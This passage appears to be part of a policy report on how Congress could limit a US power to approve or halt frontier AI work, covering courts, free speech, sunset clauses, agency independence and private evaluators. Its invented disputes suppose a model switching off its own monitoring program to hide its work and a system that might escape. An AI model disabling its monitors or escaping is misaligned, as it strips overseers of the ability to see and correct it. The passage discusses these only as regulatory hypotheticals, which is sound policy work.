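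A list of safeguards has weaknesses too. It would miss dangers that its drafters hadn't thought of, and companies might satisfy the wording while protection got worse. For example, a company could meet a requirement for human review by having one person approve a thousand changes a day, which is too many to check. Congress could rule that out by requiring "meaningful" review, but officials would then have more room to decide what the word meant. The list would also need regular updates, and each update would be a chance to add a requirement that had more to do with politics than safety.

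## Can courts stop an approval power from being misused?

Courts can stop some misuse of an approval power, but much depends on who has to bring the case and whether the company can keep working during it. Judges are fairly good at noticing when an official has gone beyond the law or skipped a required step, but they are much less willing to reject an official's prediction that a model is dangerous. A company that has to stop work during a six-month case loses that time even if it wins.

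Judicial review is a court's power to examine a government decision and set it aside. Without it, officials could ignore the narrow mandates described in the previous section.

### Who has to sue?

Under a court-first rule, the agency can't stop anything until a judge agrees. Anthropic's October draft bill works this way, and the case would go to the federal district court in Washington, CNA reported. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the Commerce Department, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, should be able to ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post by thezvi, includes his statement with hostile commentary. A company normally continues its work while the judge decides, so the public bears the risk of delay.

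Under a provisional-order rule, the agency can stop the work at once, but its order lapses unless a court upholds it within a set time. Anthropic suggests this in its June framework as one option for imminent catastrophic risks. The company bears the burden of the delay until the deadline. If the court hasn't ruled by then, the work resumes and the public is exposed to the risk.

In American regulation, the agency usually acts and the company must then sue. The June export order worked this way, and the AI Kill Switch Act would too. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this pattern. Its provisional orders would expire, but the commerce secretary could replace one with a final order without asking a judge.

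Under an ordinary approval power, the company also has to sue if the agency refuses a permit or doesn't respond. Congress could shift that burden to the agency by requiring that the permit be granted automatically unless the agency goes to court within a fixed number of days.

### One dispute, three timetables

Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to run its experiments, and an evaluator reports that a monitoring program has shut down twice. The agency thinks the model shut it down to hide its work. The company blames a faulty software update. Halting the model would cost the company $20 million a day in lost research.

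In this invented timetable, the agency takes 4 days to prepare a case and the judge takes 20 days to hear both sides. If the company has to sue, the company takes 10 days to decide and file. The judge might suspend the order on day 30, or leave it in place until a full trial ends on day 200.

| Rule | When the model stops | If the agency is right | If the agency is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
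| Court first | Day 24, if the judge agrees | 24 days of danger | The company loses only its legal costs |
| Provisional order | At once | No further danger, if the court upholds the order in time | 24 days lost, worth $480 million |
| Company must sue | At once | No further danger | 30 to 200 days lost, worth $600 million to $4 billion |

If the agency is right half the time, the provisional order does less damage than the court-first rule when a truly dangerous model causes expected harm of more than $20 million a day. That is equivalent to a 1 in 50,000 chance each day of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the agency is right one time in ten, the threshold rises to $180 million a day, or a daily chance of about 1 in 5,600.

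The provisional order looks attractive on these sums, which leave out what officials could obtain by threatening to use it. An official who can impose a 24-day stop at will can offer to spare the company a loss of $480 million. If the stop could last 200 days, that loss would be $4 billion. Under the court-first rule, the official can threaten only a lawsuit, which is a weak threat if a judge would throw it out.

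Under any of these rules, a company that wins will usually get no compensation for the lost time. A private party that asks a federal judge for a temporary order normally has to put up money to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong, but the rules of court exempt the federal government from this.

### What does a judge examine?

Most lawsuits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Under it, a judge can ask whether Congress gave the agency the power it used, whether the evidence supports the decision, whether the agency followed the required procedure and whether it violated anyone's constitutional rights.

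The first question is whether an agency has the legal authority to require approval. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) argues that no existing agency has the power to license AI models or impose secrecy rules on AI research, so Congress would have to grant that power clearly. The paper is a later version of the analysis by Mark and Scher, and the institute that published it calls it a starting point for future work.

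Two Supreme Court decisions support this. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court rejected a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal because an agency needs clear authorization for decisions of great economic and political significance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. Mark has no doubt that AI licensing would be a major question. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear law means, instead of accepting any reasonable reading by the agency. In February 2026, the court also ruled that an emergency powers law didn't let the president impose tariffs, though he had tied them to national emergencies.

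These decisions protect companies best against improvised powers like the June order. They would do much less against an approval law, because Congress would have granted the power openly. Courts also will not make Congress write a narrow law. The Constitution requires only that Congress give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court kept that test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), and in 1943 it accepted a principle as loose as the "public interest" for broadcasting.

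When a judge reviews how an agency used evidence, the question is whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". An agency fails this test if it relied on factors that Congress didn't want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence. In the invented dispute, officials would probably lose if they never examined the software update, but would probably win if they examined it and chose the more alarming of two plausible explanations. Judges can use the test to overturn careless decisions and some that rest on pretexts, but agencies still have a lot of room to be too cautious.

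Courts can block a government decision even when officials invoke national security. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, as a company tied to China's military, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. A federal judge suspended the listing two months later. The Pentagon had based much of its case on an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI.

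Anthropic's June framework would give judges another way to detect a pretext. It suggests requiring the agency to hold all covered models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards. A company could then win by showing that officials had let a rival continue after a similar incident. The company would need the rival's confidential test results to prove this, so a judge might have to read them in private.

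The right to a fair procedure is less certain. Mark argues that the government must define when a developer gains a legal interest in its model, because due process protects people against losing something they already have. A company would normally have a better claim to a hearing when an agency withdraws its permit than while waiting for its first one. A company might therefore have less constitutional protection under an approval law than under a stop order, unless Congress wrote the hearing into the law.

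Mark also worries that an AI agency would be too slow. The White House budget office can take 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public may get 60 days to comment, and the final rule may need another 90 days of review. Together these steps can take 240 days, not counting the time it takes to write the rule. Mark wants Congress to exempt AI regulators from much of this process. There is a good case for an exemption when a technical test goes out of date, but companies would lose some of the material they could use in court, such as the agency's published answers to objections.

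### What weakens judicial review?

National security is the most obvious reason for judges to defer to the government. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a worker's security clearance, the Supreme Court said that courts are traditionally reluctant to interfere in military and security matters. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even by teaching them to resolve disputes peacefully. The government didn't have to prove that the lessons would lead to an attack. Mark considers *Holder* useful for AI regulators, who would also be trying to prevent harm they couldn't show was imminent. But judges' reluctance to interfere would also help an official who exaggerated a danger in order to pressure a company.

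*Loper Bright* doesn't stop judges from deferring to security officials, because it concerns the meaning of laws and judges defer to those officials mostly about facts and predictions. The two opposite rulings on Anthropic's supply chain designation show how unpredictable the result can be.

Congress could tell judges to defer less, and *Egan* left room for that. Since 1974, the Freedom of Information Act has required judges to decide for themselves whether the government may withhold a classified document. They still rarely order officials to release one, so a similar instruction in an AI law might change less than Congress intended.

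Secret evidence further weakens judicial review. A judge can read classified material privately, but the company can't point out errors in evidence it hasn't seen. Just Security complained that private letters like the one to Anthropic leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat.

A company has some right to know why the government ruled against it. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a naval training site in Oregon. The law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the federal appeals court in Washington held in 2014 that Ralls had a constitutional right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. That precedent would help an AI company, but the ruling came almost two years after the order, and a company can't delay a training run that long.

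Judges also lack technical training, which is a bigger problem for some questions than for others. In the invented dispute, a court-appointed expert could study the computer logs and perhaps find out what had switched off the monitor. But no expert can settle whether a research programme is "safe enough". This is another advantage of letting officials act when a safeguard is missing, because a court can determine, with expert help, whether a model can switch off its own monitor.

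Courts can stop misuse only if somebody sues, and a company that needs its next permit from the same officials may decide not to. Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech sued over the June order, but Anthropic took no part in the lawsuit. According to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*, Anthropic referred instead to an earlier statement that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. Fear may not explain this, since Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in two courts at the time. It may have expected negotiation to be faster.

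If an agency stopped a company from using an unreleased model internally, the company would probably be the only party able to sue. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports. But no customer has a contract for a model the company has never offered. If the company then chose not to sue, no court would review the agency's decision. A court-first rule avoids this because the agency has to bring the case, even if the company is afraid to.

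### What remains when Congress excludes review

Export law shows how much judicial review Congress can take away. The U.S. Code provides that the government's functions under the Export Control Reform Act "shall not be subject to" most of the Administrative Procedure Act, apart from certain penalty proceedings. The exclusion covers both the sections that require public notice and comment on new rules and the sections that let people sue an agency over an arbitrary decision. Anthropic therefore couldn't have asked a judge to cancel the June letter just because the evidence was poor.

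A company can still bring two kinds of claim. It can argue that officials violated the Constitution, for example by punishing it for its opinions, or that they acted *ultra vires*, meaning outside the powers Congress gave them. A Lawfare article about a similar bar on court review, in the procurement law that Hegseth used against Anthropic, explained that a statute doesn't shield actions outside the authority it grants.

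But an ultra vires claim is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese company challenged the Commerce Department's decision to blacklist it over alleged forced labour. The company argued that export law didn't allow a listing for human rights abuses. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company hadn't shown that officials had violated a clear and specific prohibition. In a 2025 case about storing nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

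The standard of review could have decided a lawsuit by Anthropic. One of its better arguments would have been that letting someone use Fable 5 over the internet doesn't "release" the underlying technology. Export officials had explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, according to the essay in the Harvard Law Review. In an ordinary case, the judge would look for the best reading of the law, and Anthropic might well have won. In an ultra vires case, the government could have won with a worse reading, as long as it wasn't plainly wrong.

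Xiaomi could challenge the Pentagon's thin evidence because ordinary judicial review applied to the law the Pentagon had used. Companies could do the same under a new AI law unless Congress excluded that review. Export law removes both the slow procedure for writing rules and a company's right to sue, but Congress could exempt an AI agency from the procedure and keep the right to sue, since different sections of the Administrative Procedure Act cover them.

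### Would the First Amendment protect AI research?

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens. American courts distrust such orders more than punishment after the speech, because the public may never hear what the government suppressed. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost 6–3 in the Supreme Court. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that disclosure would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country to justify blocking it.

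In a rare exception in 1979, a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. Mark thinks a rule classifying AI research would also be a prior restraint and would need hard evidence of danger to survive in court.

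Licensing raises a different problem, which the Supreme Court dealt with in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland made cinemas submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without asking, although the state agreed that the board would have approved it. The court overturned his conviction because the law had too few safeguards:

- The censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film.
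- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either allow the film or go to court.
- The court must decide promptly.

For AI, the second safeguard would stop a regulator from blocking a project by ignoring the application. The regulator would have to allow the work or take the company to court, much as under the provisional-order rule.

The safeguards required by *Freedman* don't apply to every permit. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could require a permit for large events in its parks without providing all of them, because the permit didn't depend on what people would say there. The city still needed standards clear enough for a judge to apply. A company relying on *Freedman* would have to show that its AI permit depended on the content of speech.

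Mark thinks some safety tests could avoid this problem because they look for dangerous conduct, such as a model deceiving its developers. A rule against producing instructions for a biological weapon is more likely to count as a restriction on content. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrow and served a compelling interest, which Mark thinks is possible. Barthold (2026), however, argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, written for the technology think tank TechFreedom, that most current proposals would fail this test. His examples, which include bans on AI companions for children and on expert advice from AI, are fairly remote from weapons.

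Both mainly concern what a model produces for other people. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects AI output, let alone training a model or using it privately. Mark treats the parts of a model separately. People write and discuss the code that trains a model, so courts would probably protect it. They are less likely to protect the weights, because nobody uses those billions of numbers to communicate an idea. A model's answers could count as the speech of the person using it, and listeners have a right to receive them.

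The argument about listeners is weaker for an unreleased model, which has no public audience. A company could reply that its own researchers read the model's answers, and could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court described the creation of information as speech. But an order to stop a system from running experiments or changing its successor restricts what the system does more than what anyone says. If the order applied regardless of the research topic, the government would probably have the better argument.

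The First Amendment would therefore help more against an official who demanded different political answers from a model than against one who delayed a training run on security grounds. A challenge to an agency that approved work on cyber defence but held back work on persuasion would fall between the two, since the agency's choice would depend on the subject of the research. A company might win that case if it could prove why the agency had treated the projects differently.

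Free-speech claims could also weaken the milder rules that supply courts with evidence. The developer xAI has challenged AB 2013, a California law requiring AI companies to disclose information about their training data. According to LawAI, the judge let the law stay in force for now but warned that xAI could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". A duty to report facts confidentially to a regulator might be easier to defend than a duty to publish them, although courts could still see confidential reporting as compelled speech.

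### Are courts too slow for a system that could do harm within hours?

If a system might escape tonight and a ruling would take 20 days, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day someone asks for it. The judge can do so without hearing the other side first if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order can last 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. Under a court-first rule, the agency could stop the hypothetical model on day 4, when it filed its case, or sooner if it filed earlier.

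Courts can also reach a final decision quickly when they have to. In the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court ruled 15 days after the government first went to court. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who dissented, called the pace "almost irresponsibly feverish". His complaint would be more serious in an AI case, where a judge might have to study an unfamiliar system as well as documents.

Finding out about the danger will often be the slowest part of the government's response. Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's October draft would give evaluators up to 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. A judge can issue a temporary order in much less time. Shortening the reporting deadline for the most urgent findings might save more time than removing the judge from the process.

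In some emergencies, officials still won't be able to wait even a few hours. Surveillance law is a possible model for these cases. The attorney general can approve emergency surveillance for foreign intelligence without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance has to stop. An AI law could similarly let the agency stop a system without a court order, then give the agency a week to file its case and the judge perhaps two more weeks to rule.

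The surveillance court is also a warning, because it usually hears only the government's side and has approved almost all the applications it has received. An AI court would need to hear the company before confirming an order, even if some of the evidence was secret. Like the FRONTIER Act, the law should also prevent the agency from issuing a second order on the same facts when the first expires. Otherwise, the agency could stop a project indefinitely with a series of short orders.

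Even one short order could do damage if an official timed it to interrupt a training run just before a competitor's launch. A judge might be reluctant to lift the order, because the judge would be blamed if the model then caused a disaster, while almost nobody would notice a harmless project being delayed another three weeks. Requiring the agency to prove its case, and ending the order automatically if it doesn't, would at least give the judge a legal reason to let the work continue.

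## Would expiry dates and divided authority keep the power limited?

An expiry date would make an approval power easier to end, but Congress has usually renewed the security powers it called temporary. Dividing the authority would probably limit the power more, as long as at least one of the bodies sharing it doesn't answer to the president. That became harder to arrange in June 2026, when the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss the leaders of agencies that Congress had meant to be independent.

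### What expires, and who has to act?

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A single order can also have an expiry date. Suppose an approval law lasts five years and an official stops a company's experiment in the first year. The company might have to wait four years for the law to expire, but if the order expired after 45 days, it could resume the experiment then. If only the orders expire, however, the agency's power to issue them has no end date.

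Short expiry dates limit stop orders, but they give officials more power over permits, because a company whose permit expires has to ask again and officials get another chance to demand something. In 1996, Congress made broadcasters harder to threaten, partly by lengthening their licences. A law meant to limit officials should therefore make stop orders short and permits long, perhaps long enough to cover a whole training run. A model can gain dangerous abilities halfway through a run, so the agency would also need a way to reopen a permit if it had new evidence.

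A sunset's effect also depends on what happens if nobody does anything.

| Design | If nobody acts | Who can keep the power alive | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic lapse | The power ends | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Section 702 surveillance |
| Renewal by the holder | The power ends | The president alone | National emergencies |
| Renewal by default | The power continues | Anyone able to block a repeal | An ordinary permanent law |

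If a power expires automatically, 218 of the 435 House members can end it by voting against renewal. If it continues by default and the president wants to keep it, opponents need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes.

### The PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept expiry dates on the other two and on a related power it had added in 2004.

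One of these provisions, Section 215, let the government demand "any tangible thing" for certain investigations (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). Congress extended it several times, including for four years in May 2011. By then the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew the classified details, warned during the 2011 debate that people would be stunned to learn how the government interpreted the law, but he wasn't allowed to say why. The public found out in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents to journalists.

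The next expiry date came in June 2015. After a one-day lapse, Congress restricted the collection of phone records and extended the three powers to December 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2016). A further extension lasted until 15 March 2020. The digital rights group EFF (2020) reported that the powers then expired because lawmakers couldn't agree on broader reforms. The NSA had already shut down its phone records programme by then, so the government had less to lose.

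The 2015 deadline gave reformers a chance to change the law, but the 2011 deadline had achieved little because most of the public didn't know what the government was doing. An approval power over internal AI work would involve even more secrets, some of them belonging to the companies. An expiry date would do little to limit that power unless legislators also had a reliable account of how officials had used it.

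### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect messages from Americans who are in touch with those targets, and the FBI can search these without a warrant.

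Congress created this power in 2008 and renewed it for several years at a time in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal made the FBI's internal approval procedures for searching Americans' data a legal requirement. The FBI reported 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The expiry date can't explain the whole drop, because the FBI had adopted the procedures before Congress required them.

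In April 2026 about 20 House Republicans joined most Democrats to block a longer renewal of Section 702 (Los Angeles Times, *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed*, 2026). Congress passed two short extensions instead. The second lasted 45 days and passed the House by 261 votes to 111 (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass another extension, and the next day Section 702 lapsed for the first time.

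The surveillance continued. A special court had approved another year of it in March, and the law keeps such approvals in force until their own expiry date. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, calculates that this one lasts until March 2027. In November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse hadn't caused a substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

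An AI law would have to specify whether orders in force when it expires remain in force. If they all ended at once, a company could restart a dangerous system the next day, but if they survived, officials could issue a batch of long orders just before the deadline. Letting orders survive is the better choice if the law also limits how long each one can last.

The lapse did give opponents of warrantless searches more bargaining power. Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, expects "a very different 702" if the new Congress writes the renewal, but he would rather pass one before then. Supporters of a quick renewal could avoid that fight by adding the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Members would then have no separate vote on whether to require warrants. Baratta (2026) reported on efforts to do this in *Intelligence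 Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. The question was still open in the latest reports from early December.

### Emergencies that presidents renew themselves

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency can use special powers in many other laws. The emergency ends after a year unless the president notifies Congress that it will continue. Presidents routinely send these notices. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 has lasted more than 45 years, and in recent years more than 40 emergencies have been in force at once.

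Congress was supposed to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but for about four decades it almost never voted on one. The original act gave the two chambers an easier way to end an emergency, without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled this method unconstitutional in 1983. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump was using to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. He vetoed their resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency by law in 2023, but President Biden signed the resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

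If the commerce secretary could renew an AI stop order just by signing a notice, the order's expiry date might become meaningless. Renewal should require new evidence and the agreement of someone outside the department, such as a judge.

### Do sunsets change laws?

Jacob Gersen, a legal scholar, argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that expiry dates are useful for dealing with newly recognized risks. Legislators can learn from the first version of a law before deciding again, and its supporters have to assemble another majority to keep it. This argument seems to apply well to AI.

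Rebecca Kysar was more critical in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), an article about expiring tax rules. She argued that politicians could use each renewal to extract more support from the businesses affected. If an AI approval law had an expiry date, companies that feared the agency would lobby against renewal, while companies that it protected from new competitors might lobby for it. Companies could therefore end up bargaining with legislators as well as with the agency.

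American states have also tried sunset laws. In 1976 Colorado passed one that would close certain agencies unless the legislature renewed them, and about three dozen states adopted similar laws within five years. Roughly a third of those states later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and rarely led to the closure of an important agency.

Anti-terrorism laws in other countries have a similar record. After bombings in Birmingham in 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which was due to last six months. Parliament kept renewing or replacing the act until it passed a permanent law in 2000. Canada's House of Commons voted 159 to 124 in 2007 to let two anti-terrorism powers lapse, but officials had hardly used them, and the Canadian Parliament restored them in 2013.

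These examples suggest that legislatures mostly let powers lapse when officials no longer value them much. Security officials would probably value an AI approval power highly, so Congress should write the first version expecting to renew it. Section 702 may turn out to be an exception, but the government won't lose that power in practice until March 2027 at the earliest.

### What if the law lapses during a crisis?

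One objection to a sunset is that oversight might end just when a dangerous system appeared. Supporters of Section 702 made a similar argument. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* quoted the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as saying that losing the power would "significantly impair U.S. security". The 2026 lapse doesn't test his claim, because collection continued.

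A better test is the federal programme that required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. It expired on 28 July 2023, even though the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. Senator Rand Paul had blocked quick passage in the Senate. Federal officials could no longer enforce the security rules, and two years later Congress still hadn't restored the programme.

When a legal power expires, officials can also be encouraged to look for another. Days before Section 702 expired, two senior Republican senators urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). If an AI approval law expired, officials could go back to export control letters like the one that shut down Fable 5. That would be easier if the law's limits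 on officials expired too, including any rule against restricting AI models in other ways.

Congress could avoid much of this by letting only the power to stop work expire. The companies' reporting duties, the outside evaluations and the ban on using other powers would remain. Officials could still see a danger coming and ask Congress to restore the power to stop work, though Congress might not act in time.

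The law should also expire under a different president. If it passed in spring 2027 and expired after two years, it would do so, because the next president takes office in January 2029. Members of Congress who trusted the officials of 2027 would then have to decide whether they trusted the new ones.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves

Until recently, the United States usually protected regulators from political pressure by putting commissions in charge of them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had five members with seven-year terms. No more than three could belong to the same party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld these limits on dismissal in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

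In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both of the FTC's Democratic members, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he had acted lawfully. The majority said that only the 1935 decision's observation about agencies that exercise "no part of the executive power" survived, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). An agency that stopped training runs would plainly exercise executive power, so Congress almost certainly couldn't protect its leaders from dismissal.

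The Federal Reserve may be an exception. In a separate case, the court voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, keep her job while her lawsuit continues, according to TPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Business Report's *Supreme Court redefines presidential authority over independent agencies* says the court cited the Fed's unique role in monetary policy. That reasoning would be hard to extend to an AI regulator.

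Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power are accountable to the public only if the president can remove them. This worry is reasonable for an AI regulator too, because voters could not directly remove a commissioner who abused the power to stop research. But elections are an unreliable check on secret decisions, and officials are less likely to refuse a presidential request if they expect to lose their jobs for refusing.

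The ruling makes little difference to the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give emergency powers to cabinet secretaries, whom presidents could already dismiss. It mainly prevents Congress from improving those bills by giving the powers to a commission whose members the president couldn't dismiss. Congress could still create a commission that had to vote in public and publish its dissents, but the president could dismiss the dissenters. After Trump's dismissals, the FTC had only two members, both Republicans.

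Any reliable independence would therefore have to come from people who don't work for the president, such as judges, legislators, private evaluators and state officials. Anthropic's June framework would let Congress override state AI laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strictest measures in the framework. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, there may be no working oversight. State reporting rules would also give the public a source of information that the president didn't control. But if several states could each stop a training run, a company might have to bargain with all of them.

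### Regulators that are also customers

The NSA was already using Mythos when the president's June 2026 executive order let the NSA's director decide which models the voluntary testing framework covered. An agency that uses the models has a reason to keep them from other customers, as the dispute over Mythos suggested. It might also approve an unsafe model because it needs it for an upcoming operation.

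Giving the decision to a different agency would remove only part of the conflict. The regulator would also need:

- its own budget and computing power, so that it didn't depend on the military to run its tests
- a rule that its copies of models, and what it learned about a company's research, could not go to other agencies
- records of who had used each test copy, which an outsider could check
- limits on borrowing staff from the Pentagon or intelligence agencies, and on their returning soon afterwards
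- a ban on discussing permits in contract negotiations

Intelligence agencies would still have to give the regulator some information, because they might know that foreign spies had broken into a company's network. Khan notes that using classified intelligence in model evaluations would require clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form. The regulator would sometimes have to warn other agencies. If its tests revealed a flaw in software used by power stations, it could tell the people who defend those stations without giving them the model.

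The Commerce Department has less use for a hacking model than the Pentagon does, but it also promotes American business, so it might be too lenient, as the Atomic Energy Commission was with reactors. Homeland Security is a less obvious choice because it defends government networks and might want the best models itself.

Separation would make it harder for the government to quietly become a model's only user, though it would mostly prevent problems that arose from convenience. A determined president could still order the regulator to share a model with the military and, after *Slaughter*, fire the agency's head for refusing. A statutory ban on such sharing would at least make the order illegal, and a company that learned of the order might be able to sue.

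### Should the government be able to use a model it has forbidden?

Congress could also bar the government from using any model it had stopped the developer from using. Officials would then gain nothing for themselves by blocking a model, which would remove one motive for a bad refusal. The rule would also keep a president from gaining exclusive access to a very capable system by declaring it too dangerous for anyone else.

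The government's own use of a model should be restricted in the same way as the developer's. If officials stopped a company from letting a model change its successor's training without human checks, no government laboratory should be able to use the model that way either, but both could still use it to translate documents. If officials banned the developer from using the model at all, the government could not use it either, except for safety tests by the regulator in an isolated facility. Without a time limit and a definition of testing, the government could use that exception to avoid the ban.

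Military officials would object that an enemy might soon have a similar model, and that the country would need its own to prepare a defence. This could be true of a model that finds flaws in software. Congress could allow a narrow defensive use if a judge approved it and the developer could do the same work. But officials would probably describe many of their requests as defensive, and judges tend to defer to the military on such questions.

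The rule could also make the regulator less careful. If the Pentagon badly wanted a model, it would have a reason to press the regulator to grant the developer's permit, even if the safety evidence was poor. A strict separation between regulator and customer would reduce this pressure, so the two measures work better together.

The rule would be hard to enforce because the government can run some models on its own systems, where the developer can't see how it uses them. Officials could also use a slightly modified copy of a forbidden model, or ask a contractor to do so. The rule would therefore have to cover copies, contractors and successors trained from the forbidden model. Someone outside the executive branch would also need the power to inspect classified systems.

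### Private evaluators

Private evaluators would take some of the judgment away from officials. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to certify AI developers. Each developer could choose whether to join and which body to use. Those that joined would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in exchange they would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

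Ball favours competition partly because he thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and be a poor choice politically. He would also regulate companies instead of individual models, because companies now update models almost weekly. This could cover a company's research practices and all of its models, including internal ones.

Officials would have less to bargain with under this system because they wouldn't decide on each project. If one certifier made an improper demand, the company could move to another. But the government would still authorize the certifiers, so it could threaten one that refused to pass on its demands. The Federal Communications Commission similarly used its power to license stations to influence the radio networks in 1941. Congress would need to limit the grounds for withdrawing a certifier's authorization as carefully as the grounds for stopping a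 model.

Competition could also make certifiers too lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies paid by the sellers of mortgage securities gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to win clients. Anthropic calls the problem "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high, and that evaluators be paid from a common industry fund. Random assignment would reduce a developer's influence over its evaluator, but it would also prevent the developer from leaving an evaluator that was under political pressure.

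Khan doubts that private evaluation is the best place to start. The private assessors that OpenAI's plan relies on don't yet exist, and she argues that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. It might well be more independent of the companies, but the president would have more influence over it.

Ball would use legal protection to encourage companies to join a voluntary system, but Anthropic says that complying with a federal system shouldn't by itself protect a company from claims under state law. Ball's incentive would be weakest for internal systems, because customers can't misuse a model that the company hasn't released. A developer that kept its best models to itself might see little reason to join, and under a voluntary system nobody could make it stop a dangerous experiment.

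Ball's plan is therefore more an alternative to an approval power than a limit on one. Private evaluators could still limit a compulsory system if officials needed an evaluator's finding before they could act. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators and third parties both oversee developers closely, partly because regulators have limited expertise and information. That arrangement would let evaluators check the evidence behind officials' claims and let officials check whether evaluators had become too friendly with the companies.

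### Requiring two bodies to agree

Requiring two bodies to approve a stop order would make it harder for one official to punish a company or interpret the grounds for refusal too broadly. Suppose, with invented figures, that each body would stop 10 percent of safe projects and 90 percent of dangerous ones. If they judged independently, they would both stop only 1 percent of safe projects, but they would also both stop only 81 percent of dangerous ones, so the share of dangerous projects that continued would rise from 10 to 19 percent.

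Dividing authority can increase the government's power over a company that needs both bodies to approve its project. If each body independently refused 10 percent of safe projects, requiring both approvals would raise the chance of refusal to 19 percent. Two sets of officials could also ask for concessions. A law that divides authority should therefore let either body approve a project but require both to agree before stopping one.

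Two cabinet departments might not judge independently, because both answer to the president, so the second body should be a court or an outside evaluator. In an emergency, the agency could issue a provisional order while the second body decided.

### Reports to Congress

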